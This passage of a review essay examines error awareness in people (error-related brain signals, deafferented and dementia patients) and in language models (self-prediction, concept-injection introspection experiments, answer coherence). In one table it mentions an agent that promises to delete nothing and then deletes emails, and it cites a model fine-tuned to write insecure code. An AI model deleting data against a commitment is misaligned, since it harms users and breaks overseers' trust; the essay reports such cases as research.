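Methylphenidate, a stimulant used to treat attention disorders, has produced a clearer improvement in error awareness. Klein and colleagues describe an experiment by Hester and colleagues in which healthy people noticed more of their errors after taking the drug than after taking a placebo. Methylphenidate increases the effects of dopamine and noradrenaline in the brain. Stimulants can also raise the heart rate, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the drug worked through the body or directly on the brain, but the direct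 effect would be enough to explain the result.

### Feelings of knowing and feelings of error

Some philosophers give the body a larger part in self-monitoring. They start with experiences such as having a name on the tip of the tongue or feeling sure of an answer that hasn't yet come to mind. Fernández Velasco and Loev (2024), in *Metacognitive Feelings*, give the example of *University Challenge*, a British television quiz whose contestants often buzz before hearing the whole question. The contestants feel that they know the answer, and if they waited until they were certain, the other team would buzz first.

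This is puzzling because the contestant seems to know something about a memory they haven't yet retrieved. Early theories held that the mind can check directly whether the memory is there. Psychologists largely abandoned this idea in the 1990s and proposed instead that people rely on cues, such as how familiar the words of the question are. Embodied theories add cues from the body. Strong versions hold that processes outside the brain, particularly in the heart and blood vessels, are part of the mechanism that produces feelings of knowing.

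Fernández Velasco and Loev explain these feelings with predictive processing. They propose that during a mental task, the brain uses changes in the internal organs to estimate how quickly the mismatch between its predictions and its input will shrink. If it expects the mismatch to shrink quickly, the feeling is pleasant, like the contestant's feeling of knowing. Slow progress feels unpleasant, like having a name on the tip of the tongue. The feeling then influences whether the person presses the buzzer, keeps searching or gives up. A feeling of error would fit this account as a sign that the task is going badly.

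In an experiment by Topolinski and Strack, people saw groups of three words. Some groups, such as "salt", "deep" and "foam", shared a hidden link (the sea), but others, such as "dream", "ball" and "book", did not. The linked words activated the muscle used for smiling and relaxed the one used for frowning. This suggests that people feel pleasure when things fit together, but the muscles may only express that pleasure.

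Goldinger and Hansen did change a bodily sensation. They gave people a recognition test and accompanied half of the items with a vibration under the seat, too faint to notice. The vibration made people more likely to say they had seen an item before, whether or not they had. They were evidently using a bodily cue, but like the disgusted faces, it produced a bias, making items seem more familiar without improving people's memory.

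Even if Fernández Velasco and Loev are right about feelings, people can find errors without them. The treasurer who adds her column again can find a mistake however calm she feels. Fernández Velasco and Loev also distinguish metacognitive feelings from judgements based on deliberate reasoning. It is unclear why an estimate of progress would have to involve the organs, since the brain already has access to the mismatch it works to reduce. Bodily signals might conveniently summarize many processes at once, which would make them useful but not indispensable.

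### Errors caught within a fraction of a second

Heart rate and sweating change slowly, but people can correct some errors very quickly. In the 1960s, the psychologist Rabbitt gave people a task with ten possible responses. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* reports that they could correct all their errors without any feedback, and that outside signals did not affect how quickly they corrected them. In *Errors and Action Monitoring*, Vidal, Burle and Hasbroucq (2020) describe a later experiment in which people corrected a wrong button press after 179 milliseconds on average, compared with 382 milliseconds for an ordinary correct response to the stimulus.

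The muscles start working at least 70 milliseconds before a press, so the typical correction had begun by about 110 milliseconds after the error. A change in heart rate or a skin response would have come too late to trigger it. A resting heart beats roughly once a second, and Scherling and colleagues needed at least three seconds between trials to measure the skin's response.

Electrodes on the scalp detect a sign of the error even earlier. When someone presses the wrong button, a negative voltage called the error-related negativity, or ERN, appears over the front and middle of the head. It starts just before the button goes down and peaks about 80 milliseconds afterwards. A smaller wave of the same kind follows correct responses, which suggests that the brain evaluates every response and reacts more strongly to errors.

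The ERN can occur even when people are unaware of their errors, although Klein and colleagues cite more recent studies in which it was smaller for unnoticed errors. A later wave called the error positivity correlates more closely with awareness.

Muscle recordings also show errors that people stop in time. Suppose people must press a button with the right thumb when they see a blue light and with the left when they see a yellow one. Sometimes the wrong thumb's muscle activates, too weakly to press the button, before the correct thumb responds. In one study, people noticed only about a third of these "partial errors". In another, people stopped 93% of wrong movements before pressing the button when the instructions stressed accuracy, but as few as 71% when the instructions stressed speed. People therefore do much of their error detection and correction without awareness, and a theory of conscious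 error perception doesn't explain that part.

Vidal and colleagues show that timing alone doesn't rule out the ERN depending on sensation from the hand. The ERN starts about 35 milliseconds after the muscle becomes active, and a nerve signal from the arm can reach the cortex in about 20 milliseconds, so the sensation of moving the wrong thumb could arrive just in time.

### A patient who could not feel her movements

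Allain, Hasbroucq and colleagues (2004), in *Response monitoring without sensory feedback*, tested this possibility with a patient who received no such sensation. A disease had damaged the large nerve fibres that carry touch and proprioception, leaving her "deafferented". In one task she chose between two responses, and in another she either pressed a button or held back.

Her errors still produced a large ERN. She could see her hand and hear the button click, but the ERN came too early to be a response to either. Her partial errors, which involve no click or completed press, also produced an ERN, smaller than for full errors but larger than for correct responses. Allain and colleagues conclude that the brain can monitor and correct its responses without sensory information. The ERN most likely relies on the efference copy, which needs no sensation from the limb.

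The error positivity, a brain wave associated with awareness, also followed her full errors. She may well have noticed them consciously, although her own report would be stronger evidence. Her case shows that an ERN can occur without feeling from the limbs, but a single patient can't show how well people like her detect errors in general.

By contrast, damage to the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, may weaken the error signal even when the eyes and body still work. In *Altered Error Processing following Vascular Thalamic Damage*, Peterburs, Pergola and colleagues (2011) tested six patients with this damage on a task in which they had to look away from a target. Their ERN was smaller than that of 28 people without the damage, possibly because the thalamus relays efference copies of eye movements and the patients had lost part of this internal route.

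Klein and colleagues describe a study by Seifert and colleagues in which patients with thalamic damage signalled only 39% of their errors, compared with 85% for healthy people of similar age. Some patients may have noticed an error but not made the effort to press an extra button. However, their error positivity was also smaller, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The thalamus relays sensations as well as efference copies, so the results don't prove that efference copies are what matters for noticing errors.

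For some actions, the brain's internal copy of the motor command (the efference copy) isn't enough to detect a mistake. In *Accuracy of Motor Error Predictions for Different Sensory Signals*, people threw a ball without being able to see their movement or the ball's flight. They still had proprioception and the efference copy, but their bad throws produced no detectable error-related negativity (ERN), a brain signal that often follows mistakes. Feedback on the result produced a strong response. Pressing the wrong button is an error as soon as the brain sends the command, but a throw can fail because of a small difference in angle or timing, so the thrower may have to see where the ball lands.

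Losing bodily sensation impairs some kinds of self-monitoring. Marshall and colleagues describe a man, I.W., who had lost the sense of touch and proprioception in his trunk and limbs. He gripped objects too tightly and could not adjust his grip to the weight he expected. When he had to rely on proprioception alone, he could not tell his own movements from movements generated by a computer. Fourneret and colleagues reported in 2002 that another patient who had lost bodily sensation resolved a conflict between an intended movement and what was visible, but did not consciously recognise the action. Evidently, a person can still correct a movement after losing the ability to recognise it as their own.

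### Patients whose bodies did not react to errors

Scherling and colleagues tested 17 patients with behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia, which damages parts of the frontal and temporal lobes, including the insula and anterior cingulate cortex. The disease changes people's emotional and social behaviour, and patients typically have little insight into their condition. For comparison, the study included 20 people with Alzheimer's disease and 35 healthy people.

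The task had 120 trials. Each began with an X, and participants had to press button 1 as quickly as possible. On a third of the trials, a tone followed, which meant they should have waited and pressed button 2 instead. Anyone who had already pressed button 1 had to correct the error by pressing button 2 at once. The program adjusted the delay before the tone so that the groups would make similar numbers of errors, though the frontotemporal patients still made more. Sensors on two fingers measured skin conductance, and a camera recorded facial expressions.

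| | Healthy people | Alzheimer's disease | Frontotemporal dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per session | 5.5 | 3.9 | 9.8 |
| Errors corrected | 99.4% | 74.8% | 94.0% |
| Extra slowing after an error | 302 ms | 630 ms | 556 ms |
| Rise in skin conductance on errors | Yes | Yes, but smaller | Not detectable |
| Embarrassment or amusement after errors | Yes | Yes | Little |

The extra slowing is how much more people slowed down after an error than after handling a tone correctly. The frontotemporal patients slowed down at least as much as healthy people and corrected nearly all of their errors, without any detectable rise in skin conductance. Their sweat glands still worked. When the researchers played a burst of loud noise before the task, the patients' skin response did not differ significantly from that of the other groups.

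The people with Alzheimer's disease showed a rise in skin conductance after errors, but they left a quarter of the errors uncorrected. They may have forgotten the instruction to correct them, or stopped correcting them to concentrate on the rest of the task. In either case, the bodily reaction did not ensure a correction, and the frontotemporal patients corrected errors without it.

However, the tone revealed the error. A participant who had pressed button 1 and then heard the tone only had to remember the rule and press button 2, which is a response to external feedback. Scherling and colleagues reasonably treat a correction as a sign that the patient was aware of the error, but that awareness could have come from the tone.

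The researchers also excluded anyone who corrected fewer than half of their errors. Patients who had lost the ability to detect errors would have been among the most likely to be excluded, so the 94% figure may be too high for people with the disease in general. The difference between 94% and 99.4% was not statistically significant, but the patients left 6% of their errors uncorrected, ten times the share for healthy people.

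Participants also judged their performance as a whole. Before the task, they predicted how many errors they would make, and afterwards they estimated how many they had made, without learning their score. In all three groups, the estimates were lower than the predictions. This made sense for the healthy people and those with Alzheimer's disease, who had made fewer errors than they predicted, but the frontotemporal patients had made more. Healthy people who made more errors tended to give higher estimates, while the frontotemporal patients' estimates were not reliably related to their performance.

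Scherling and colleagues suggest that emotions such as embarrassment make an error personally significant. A patient who feels no embarrassment may correct each mistake without concluding that anything is wrong. For example, such a patient might steer back into the lane every time the car drifts and never consider giving up driving. This is the study's most interesting support for the embodied view, because it suggests that a bodily or emotional reaction helps people learn about themselves from their errors.

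The data support this only weakly. The strength of the skin response did not significantly predict people's estimates of their errors. Scherling and colleagues cite an earlier study in which patients with this disease did not revise their view of their abilities even after being told exactly how they had performed. Failing to sense their errors can't explain this, because they had been told their results. Since the disease damages several frontal systems, the missing skin response and the missing insight may be separate effects of the same damage.

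### Which signals were missing

The patients in these studies lacked different signals, and none of them had lost all contact with the body.

| People studied | What they had lost | What they still had | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deafferented patient doing button tasks | Touch and proprioception | Signals from the internal organs, sight, hearing, efference copies | ERN and error positivity on errors |
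| I.W. | Touch and proprioception in the trunk and limbs | Signals from the internal organs, sight, hearing | Could not identify his own movements by proprioception |
| Patients with frontotemporal dementia | Rise in skin conductance after errors | Touch, proprioception, hearing, skin response to noise | Corrected 94% of errors but misjudged the total |
| Patients with thalamic damage | Part of a relay inside the brain | The body and its reactions | Weaker ERN, and fewer errors signalled |

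The deafferented patient's case is strong evidence about movement but weak evidence about interoception, because her disease affected the large nerve fibres. Marshall and colleagues explain that pain, temperature and itch travel along thinner, slower fibres, which feed the brain's interoceptive areas. She could presumably still feel hunger or a racing heart, so Allain and colleagues' findings are consistent with Ullsperger and colleagues' claim.

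The study of frontotemporal patients comes closer to testing that claim, but the patients lacked one bodily reaction to errors, which isn't the same as being unable to sense the body. Their hearts may still have reacted to errors, since the researchers measured only the skin. Because the disease attacks the insula, among other areas, the patients' interoception may have been poor in ways the study did not measure.

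High spinal cord injuries interrupt far more of the signals between body and brain, though not those that travel through the vagus nerve. According to Marshall and colleagues, people with these injuries could not judge their own emotional response to frightening or angry scenes, but could recognise the emotions in others. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* takes the opposite view of emotion in general, calling the evidence against an important role for bodily responses "rather overwhelming". It also rejects Damasio's proposal that such responses normally help people make decisions. But this dispute is about emotions and choices, not about noticing mistakes, and someone who misjudges their own anger might still notice at once that they had pressed the wrong button.

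A better test of the claim would use people with pure autonomic failure, a disease in which the nerves that regulate the heart, blood vessels and sweat glands degenerate. They would do a task with no external signs of their errors and report after each trial whether they had been right. If they noticed as many errors as healthy people, it would be hard to argue that awareness of an error depends on the body's reaction to it. If they noticed fewer, the researchers would still have to rule out fatigue and the effects of low blood pressure on the brain as causes.

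### From people to machines

The case of the deafferented patient is evidence against the idea that every system, living or artificial, must feel its own movements to notice its mistakes. Even if people did turn out to need a bodily signal, machines might not, because the human need could come from how the human brain evolved.

These patients also don't settle whether people need bodily signals to learn to notice their mistakes, because they had normal bodily signals for years before they fell ill. The deafferented patient's brain could have learned what a wrong movement is like while she could still feel her hands.

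The frontotemporal patients could deal with individual errors and still have a poor idea of how many they had made. A machine that catches single errors may likewise estimate its overall reliability poorly. People may rely partly on embarrassment to get from noticing single errors to judging their overall reliability, whereas a machine could use a stored record of its errors.

Most of the human experiments study slips, in which a person knows the right response but makes the wrong one. The closest parallel in a language model is therefore an error planted in its working, rather than a false birthday.

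People are much worse at noticing their mistakes when they don't know the right answer. Klein and colleagues point out that people who misunderstand a situation often act with high confidence and miss their errors. Someone who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia won't feel uneasy saying so, even if their heart and nerves are healthy.

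## Whether a model's judgement of itself draws on its own internal states

Language models may judge their own answers by how hard the question is, much as a teacher who has set the same exam for years can predict which questions a new pupil will get wrong without knowing anything about the pupil. Gemma's verdicts separate its right answers from its wrong ones, but a defender of the embodied view can reply that Gemma has only learned which questions are hard for anyone. The defender can deny that this knowledge about questions is self-monitoring.

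On this view, the model lacks what philosophers call privileged access, a way of knowing one's own states that nobody else has. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger. A person knows whether they are hungry without watching their own behaviour, but everyone else has to look for signs.

Researchers can test this objection by giving a second model the same outward evidence about the first and comparing how well each predicts the first model's behaviour. If the second model does equally well, there is no reason to think the first has a private source of information that helps.

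### Predicting oneself

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, ran this test with questions about hypothetical situations. Given the words "Near the summits of Mount", a model might continue with "Fuji". In a separate conversation, the researchers would ask the model what the second character of its response to those words would be. The model had to give the right answer, "u", without writing out any reasoning.

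They fine-tuned (further trained) Meta's Llama 70B on facts of this kind about itself, and OpenAI's GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama. They then tested both on datasets that neither had trained on. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result.

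The model's predictions of its own behaviour also changed when that behaviour changed. Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and this training also altered how GPT-4o responded to other prompts. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, GPT-4o's predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time, although the new training had not asked it any questions about itself.

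However, the models couldn't predict properties of longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. They also had no advantage in predicting whether they would switch their answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", a task closer to self-monitoring than predicting the second letter of an answer such as "Fuji". Llama predicted its own switches with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

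Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts its own behaviour by simulation, internally computing what it would say and then working out a property of that output. This would explain why models predict themselves poorly when the output is long. It would also make self-prediction less useful for catching errors, because a model that would answer "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital would simulate the answer "Sydney". The simulation could help only if it also showed that other answers were nearly as likely.

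Two studies from 2025 questioned how much such results prove. Song, Hu and Mahowald asked models about their knowledge of language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, and compared the replies with the probabilities the models assigned to sentences. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than other models' replies did. The study also offers another explanation for Binder and colleagues' results: models predict similar models better, and every model is most similar to itself. A model could therefore predict itself better than other models can without any access to its own internal states.

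The other study, by Song, Lederman, Hu and Mahowald, concerned temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Earlier work had shown that a model could sometimes estimate its own temperature after producing some text. But *In-Context Neurofeedback* explains that a different model could infer the temperature just as well from the same prompt and text. Song and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter test. As *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) summarises it, a self-report must be more reliable than any judgement an outsider could reach with the same amount of computation or less.

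*Would this change your answer?* (2026) also found that models had no advantage in judging themselves. Researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about how altering a prompt would change a model's answer. Each model learned about itself and about the other, and on claims about either one, the other model did as well as the model itself. Both models are small, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

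### Predicting one's own errors

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, applied the test to errors. They gave the same questions to three models of similar size, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and recorded each model's activations at the end of the question. They then trained probes to predict whether, for example, Llama would answer correctly. One probe used Llama's activations and others used those of a different model. They measured

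advantage = AUROC using the model's own activations − best AUROC using another model's.

On the full set of maths questions, a model's own internal states predicted its success no better than another model's did. On factual questions, they had little or no advantage for two of the three models. These results could mean that a model's internal states reflect only how hard a question is for anyone. But they could also arise if each model had private information about itself, because the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the maths questions. Signs that Qwen was about to succeed were therefore good evidence that Llama would succeed too.

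Ashuach and colleagues removed this overlap by looking only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations now had an advantage of about 5% in AUROC, which was statistically significant in every comparison. On maths questions, they still had no advantage.

This difference makes sense because Qwen's activations can't reveal whether Llama has stored a particular birthday, while the difficulty of a sum depends mostly on the sum itself. The objection therefore seems right about much of a model's ability to predict its errors, but wrong about some of it. However, the probes read the activations before the model had answered, so the experiment shows that they contain private information about whether the model will know something. It doesn't show that they contain private information about whether a finished answer is wrong, or that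 the model uses the information they do contain.

To find out whether a model's report about itself depends on its internal state, researchers have to change the state and see whether the report changes. Comparing the model's accuracy with an outside observer's isn't enough. A nurse with a thermometer may detect a fever as reliably as the patient does, but that doesn't mean the patient relies on the thermometer.

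### Injecting a concept

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Claude models made by Anthropic, his employer. To find a pattern for "bread", he recorded a model's activations just before it responded to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that he might inject a "thought" and asked whether it detected one. On some trials, he changed the activations as follows:

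new activations = original activations + strength × pattern for "bread".

The text was the same with or without the injection, so the model could not have found the answer by reading it. To succeed, the model had to report an injected thought before mentioning the concept's word, and then identify the concept. Claude Opus 4.1 did this on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Injections also did not make it say "yes" to unrelated questions whose answer was "no".

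*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts and two large open-weight models. The table gives the rates at the best layer for each measure. For the two open-weight models, the rates cover only coherent responses.

| Model | Detected an injection | Named it correctly | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | About 20% or more | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
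| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

A model with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 10% could still produce no false alarms in 30 trials, so the true rates may be higher than those observed. But even a 10% rate would be far below Qwen's detection rate.

When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 74.8% of the time. The wrong guesses were unrelated to the injected concept. When the researchers stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply, it detected injections about as often but mentioned the right word much less often. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and then make up the content. On their account, the models name the right concept mainly because the continuing injection makes that word more likely.

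This matters less for error detection, since a system can reject a wrong birthday without knowing the right one. More worryingly, injections also led Qwen to affirm plainly false claims. At one setting where detection worked well, it said 29% of the time that it could feel hands, after the researcher had claimed to be able to give it that sensation. It also said "yes" 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It detected real injections more often than this at the same setting, so a tendency to say "yes" explains only part of the result.

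Singh and colleagues also point out that in Lindsey's experiment, a model's internal state was unusual only in trials with an injection, so a model could succeed by noticing only that something was odd. They added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept. Four models with public weights frequently mistook these for injections, even when the instructions explained the difference. The models were therefore somewhat sensitive to unusual states, but couldn't reliably tell whether an injection or the prompt had caused them.

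### Signals that a model denies

A model may also respond internally to an injected concept but output "No" when asked whether it detects one. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces detection in Gemma 3 27B to internal features that respond to the injection and suppress other features that would otherwise produce the answer "No". Naming the concept depends on largely separate mechanisms in later layers.

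Training strongly affects whether this signal influences the model's answer. Before Gemma was trained as an assistant, it claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Afterwards, it detected 10.8% of injections at a moderate strength and had no false alarms. When the researchers then removed a direction in the activations associated with refusing requests, detection rose to 63.8%, but the model also gave false alarms on 7.3% of trials without an injection. The researchers suspect that assistants learn to deny having thoughts, and that this habit keeps them from reporting some of what they detect.

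*Latent Introspection* (2026) describes a similar gap between signal and report. The researchers injected a concept during one turn of a conversation, stopped the injection, and asked about it in the next turn. The model's most likely answer was "no" with or without the injection, but the injection changed the probabilities of its answers, and changed them more for this question than for unrelated ones. A test that looks only at the model's stated answer can therefore underestimate how much its internal states affect its judgement.

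Nobody injects patterns into a chatbot during ordinary use, and Lindsey acknowledges that his method is unnatural. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) provides some evidence that the ability isn't limited to injected patterns. It reports that the components that detect anomalies also help a model report signals that arise naturally, although those signals were not errors.

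### A word the model did not choose

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to error detection. He showed a model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, then wrote the reply himself, using an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked the model whether it had meant to say that, it usually said the word was an accident.

He then repeated the exchange with the pattern for "bread" injected while the model was reading the sentence, before the reply. Opus 4.1 disowned the word less often, and sometimes invented a reason for choosing it. Injecting the pattern after the reply did not have this effect. So the model was using its earlier activations, which carried something like an intention, as well as judging whether "bread" suited the sentence.

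This resembles the use of an efference copy, and it too needs no sensation from a body. It is the best evidence among these experiments that a model's earlier internal states contribute to monitoring its output. But like the comparator, this check can't detect a mistaken intention. If a model intends to say that Adam Kalai was born on 3 July, and that date is wrong, the check won't detect the error.

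### Does any of this count as introspection?

The answer depends partly on what counts as introspection. The philosophers Kammerer and Frankish deliberately define it broadly, saying that a system introspects if it represents its own current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its behaviour. Comsa and Shanahan, who ran the original temperature experiment, call their similar view a "lightweight" account. It doesn't require consciousness or a special inner sense. A broad definition is appealing because animals and machines might know their own states in ways that people don't, and a definition based on people would exclude those ways.

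In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova argues that this account leaves out what makes introspection distinctive. One of her objections is that a language model has no persistent subject to do the introspecting. Each step of a conversation is a separate processing event, possibly in a different data centre, and she holds that only the written record connects these steps. A fictional character's diary can likewise be full of self-examination even though the character doesn't exist.

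The claim about the written record is too strong, because in *Latent Introspection* the stored activations carried an injected concept from one turn to the next. Zakharova could reply that stored activations don't amount to a self either, and she may be right. But a system doesn't need a lasting self to find an error, just as a proofreader can find mistakes in a stranger's manuscript without remembering them later.

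Zakharova also objects that models base their self-reports on public text. A person who feels hungry can't sensibly wonder whether the hungry person is somebody else. But a model that infers a high sampling temperature from a wild paragraph could draw the same conclusion about a paragraph by another model. Zakharova compares the model to a person who rereads their own paragraph about elephants and decides that the writer must have been anxious.

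This is convincing about temperature, and Song and colleagues' finding that an outsider does equally well supports it. It doesn't apply directly to concept injection, where the text stays the same, but something like the mistake she describes does occur there. Lederman and Mahowald showed an injected model a transcript of another model and asked whether the other model had received an injection. At many layers, it said "yes" about as often as it did when asked about itself. They first took the layers where the two rates differed as evidence of direct access, but lost confidence in that interpretation after finding that a longer prompt about the model itself also lowered detection.

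A defender of embodiment could use this objection to argue that a body would supply the sense of "me" that Qwen seems to lack. Zakharova notes that proprioception and sensations such as hunger provide information that is immediately about the person who has them. This is probably the best philosophical reason to think that a body matters for self-knowledge, but a system could know that an answer is its own without knowing whether the answer is wrong.

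Zakharova also objects that the lightweight account covers far too much. She imagines a heating system whose thermostats monitor each room, share their readings, adjust the temperature and send updates to the owner's phone. The system monitors and regulates itself, but nobody would say that it introspects. Kammerer and Frankish could answer that room temperatures aren't mental states. She replies that the mechanism could still be identical to one that monitors mental states, because their definition doesn't require a system to represent its states *as* mental.

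She also gives sweating and the immune system as examples of self-monitoring without introspection. If she is right, much of the bodily regulation that Kadambi and colleagues find missing in AI isn't introspection either. A defender of the embodied view therefore can't demand introspection in this rich sense from a machine while accepting ordinary regulation as enough in an animal.

### What detecting an error requires

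A system needs to know something about Australia, but nothing about itself, to reject "Sydney" as the country's capital. People often judge their own beliefs in the same way. Someone who wonders whether they believe the shop is open will usually think about the shop's hours, not examine their own mind.

A model could detect many of its errors using only information that any other model could have. Access to its own internal states would help with what an outsider can't observe, such as whether it recalled a date or guessed. If two answers look equally plausible but the model guessed only one of them, a signal from those states could distinguish the two. Ashuach and colleagues' results suggest that this extra information exists for facts but is modest.

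A racing heart is also an ambiguous sign of error. A contestant's heart may race because she doubts her answer or because she has just run up the stairs, and she has to work out which. Psychologists think that people infer even their feelings of knowing from cues. Qwen's reports have a similar weakness, since it detects that something is unusual and then attributes this to an apple. If a racing heart can contribute to self-monitoring despite its ambiguity, so can an ambiguous signal in a network's activations.

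Stronger evidence of real access would come from combining the methods above and applying them to a model's ordinary mistakes:

1. The model judges its own finished answers. An outsider at least as capable, trained on the model's past results, judges the same answers from the text. The model should do better, especially on questions where the outsider's own success is no guide to the model's.
2. Researchers alter the internal signal and leave the text unchanged. The model's verdict should change accordingly, as Gemma's stated confidence did when Kumaran and colleagues replaced the activations at the newline.
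3. Researchers produce a similar internal state through the prompt alone. The model should be able to tell this from a change made directly to its activations.

Singh and colleagues would still want evidence of a separate process inside the model that represents its other processes. They point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grew too large, and the report would be accurate even though the rule represented nothing about the network's states. Researchers could look for the separate process by disabling it and checking whether the model still answered questions normally. Finding it would be evidence of introspection in a strong sense, but a simple rule would be enough to catch a false birthday, provided that it responded to errors.

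## Whether a system without a body can notice that it contradicts itself

A system can look for contradictions among its own statements without any evidence about the world. But its statements can be consistent and still wrong, as the example of Adam Kalai's birthday showed. The forms of incoherence differ mainly in how hard it is to bring the conflicting items together for comparison.

| Form | Example | What the system has to compare |
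|---|---|---|
| Contradiction within an answer | A report puts a town's population at 40,000, then at 60,000 | Two passages of one text |
| Different answers to the same question | A model calls a medicine safe, but unsafe when the user rewords the question | Answers from separate conversations |
| Probabilities that don't fit together | 70% that it will rain and 50% that it won't | Numbers, often from separate answers |
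| Drift over a long task | An agent agrees to delete nothing, then deletes emails | A current action and an old commitment |

A system's actions can also conflict with its words. *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (2025) cites work in which models gave one answer when asked for an opinion and another when asked what they would do. But *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that, in simple decisions under uncertainty, the probabilities models state are fairly good measures of their beliefs, especially for highly capable models.

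### A sure loss

Suppose a system gives a probability of 0.7 to rain tomorrow and 0.5 to no rain. If it treats these as fair prices, it will pay 0.70 for a bet that pays 1 if it rains, and 0.50 for a bet that pays 1 if it doesn't. It has spent 1.20, and exactly one of the bets will pay:

1 − (0.70 + 0.50) = −0.20.

The system loses 0.20 whatever the weather. It can discover this in advance without sensing anything, if it has both numbers, can add, and knows that a claim and its denial can't both be true.

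*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) uses the same idea to measure the size of a conflict. The forecaster's probabilities serve as opening prices, and a trader earns a reward, on a logarithmic scale, for moving them closer to the truth. In this example, the trader can guarantee a profit by moving the price of rain to

√(0.7 × 0.5) / [√(0.7 × 0.5) + √(0.3 × 0.5)] ≈ 0.60

and the price of no rain to 0.40. The profit is about 0.04 in either case. The new prices are coherent, but they are only a compromise between the old ones, and the true chance of rain could be 10%.

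### What a body might contribute

The addition is easy because the example gives both numbers together. A system that gave one number yesterday and the other today, in a different conversation, doesn't have both to add. Even a system that had both could work out that they add up to 1.2 and continue without correcting them.

Someone who favours embodiment can therefore argue that noticing a contradiction is the easy part, and that a system also needs something to keep track of its earlier commitments and something to make a conflict between them matter. In animals, a persistent, regulated body does both. An animal that became thirsty in the morning is still thirsty in the afternoon, so it keeps searching for water even if it doesn't remember starting. It also can't walk to the river and stay in the shade at the same time, and it will suffer if it keeps switching between the two. Iacoboni addresses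 the second requirement, claiming that a system that faces no consequences has no intrinsic reason to stay consistent.

A system without a body might notice its own contradictions if it has memory and a trained habit of checking. A lawyer can find two conflicting clauses in a contract because both are on paper and she is trained to look for conflicts. Zakharova's objection that a language model has no lasting self matters little here, because only the record has to last. If so, models should become more coherent when researchers give them better records or train them to check, and less coherent when they lose the record. If a body is essential, these changes should make little difference.

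### Asking the same question many times

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, asked a range of models 175 questions, repeating each question 20 times per model. A model's answers can vary because a question is ambiguous or the model has no preference, so variation doesn't always mean that the model is incoherent. In one earlier study, for example, models had to choose which country's citizens to save, but when other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time. Graham and colleagues therefore used short, clear questions with high stakes or an obviously desirable answer.

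Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted each set of 20 answers into positions that no single speaker could sincerely hold together. The researchers then calculated

H = −Σ p × ln p,

where p is the share of answers in each position. A model that always takes the same position scores 0. One that splits evenly between two positions scores 0.69, and one that departs from its usual position once in 20 answers scores 0.20.

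Models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 0.06 and kept to a single position on 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model. Models fine-tuned on narrow sets of examples scored 0.10 to 0.85 higher. One of these, trained to write insecure code, gave five incompatible accounts of itself when asked who it was. When the researchers mixed ordinary examples into the training data of two other fine-tuned models, their coherence returned to normal, although the number of trials was small. None of these models had a body, so training alone can greatly affect coherence.

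The method counts only glaring contradictions, so the low scores don't prove that the leading models are coherent. The models also didn't detect any contradictions themselves, because they were never shown their 20 answers together.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models harder tasks, including science questions and programming problems, usually at least 30 times each. They divided each model's error into two parts:

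error = bias² + variance.

A model's error has a systematic part, called bias, and a random part, called variance, which comes from answers that change between attempts. A model that chooses B every time when the answer is C has only bias. Hägele and colleagues define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error. In Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3, it rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Harder questions usually need more reasoning, but the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, though a larger share of their error was random.

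Hägele and colleagues also report that larger models are sometimes more incoherent. In the Qwen3 family, error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions but tended to rise, noisily, on the hardest ones. Graham and colleagues dispute the measure and say that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend on the same data. Error-incoherence can mislead because it is variance's share of the error, which can rise even as a model's answers become steadier. If a larger model reduces bias² from 0.30 to 0.05 and variance from 0.10 to 0.05, its error-incoherence doubles from 25% to 50%.

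Separating random errors (variance) from systematic ones (bias) is still useful for self-monitoring, because comparing repeated answers can expose only the random errors. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same. An agent can't use averaging to correct an action it has already taken and can't undo, such as sending an email.

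### Probabilities that should fit together

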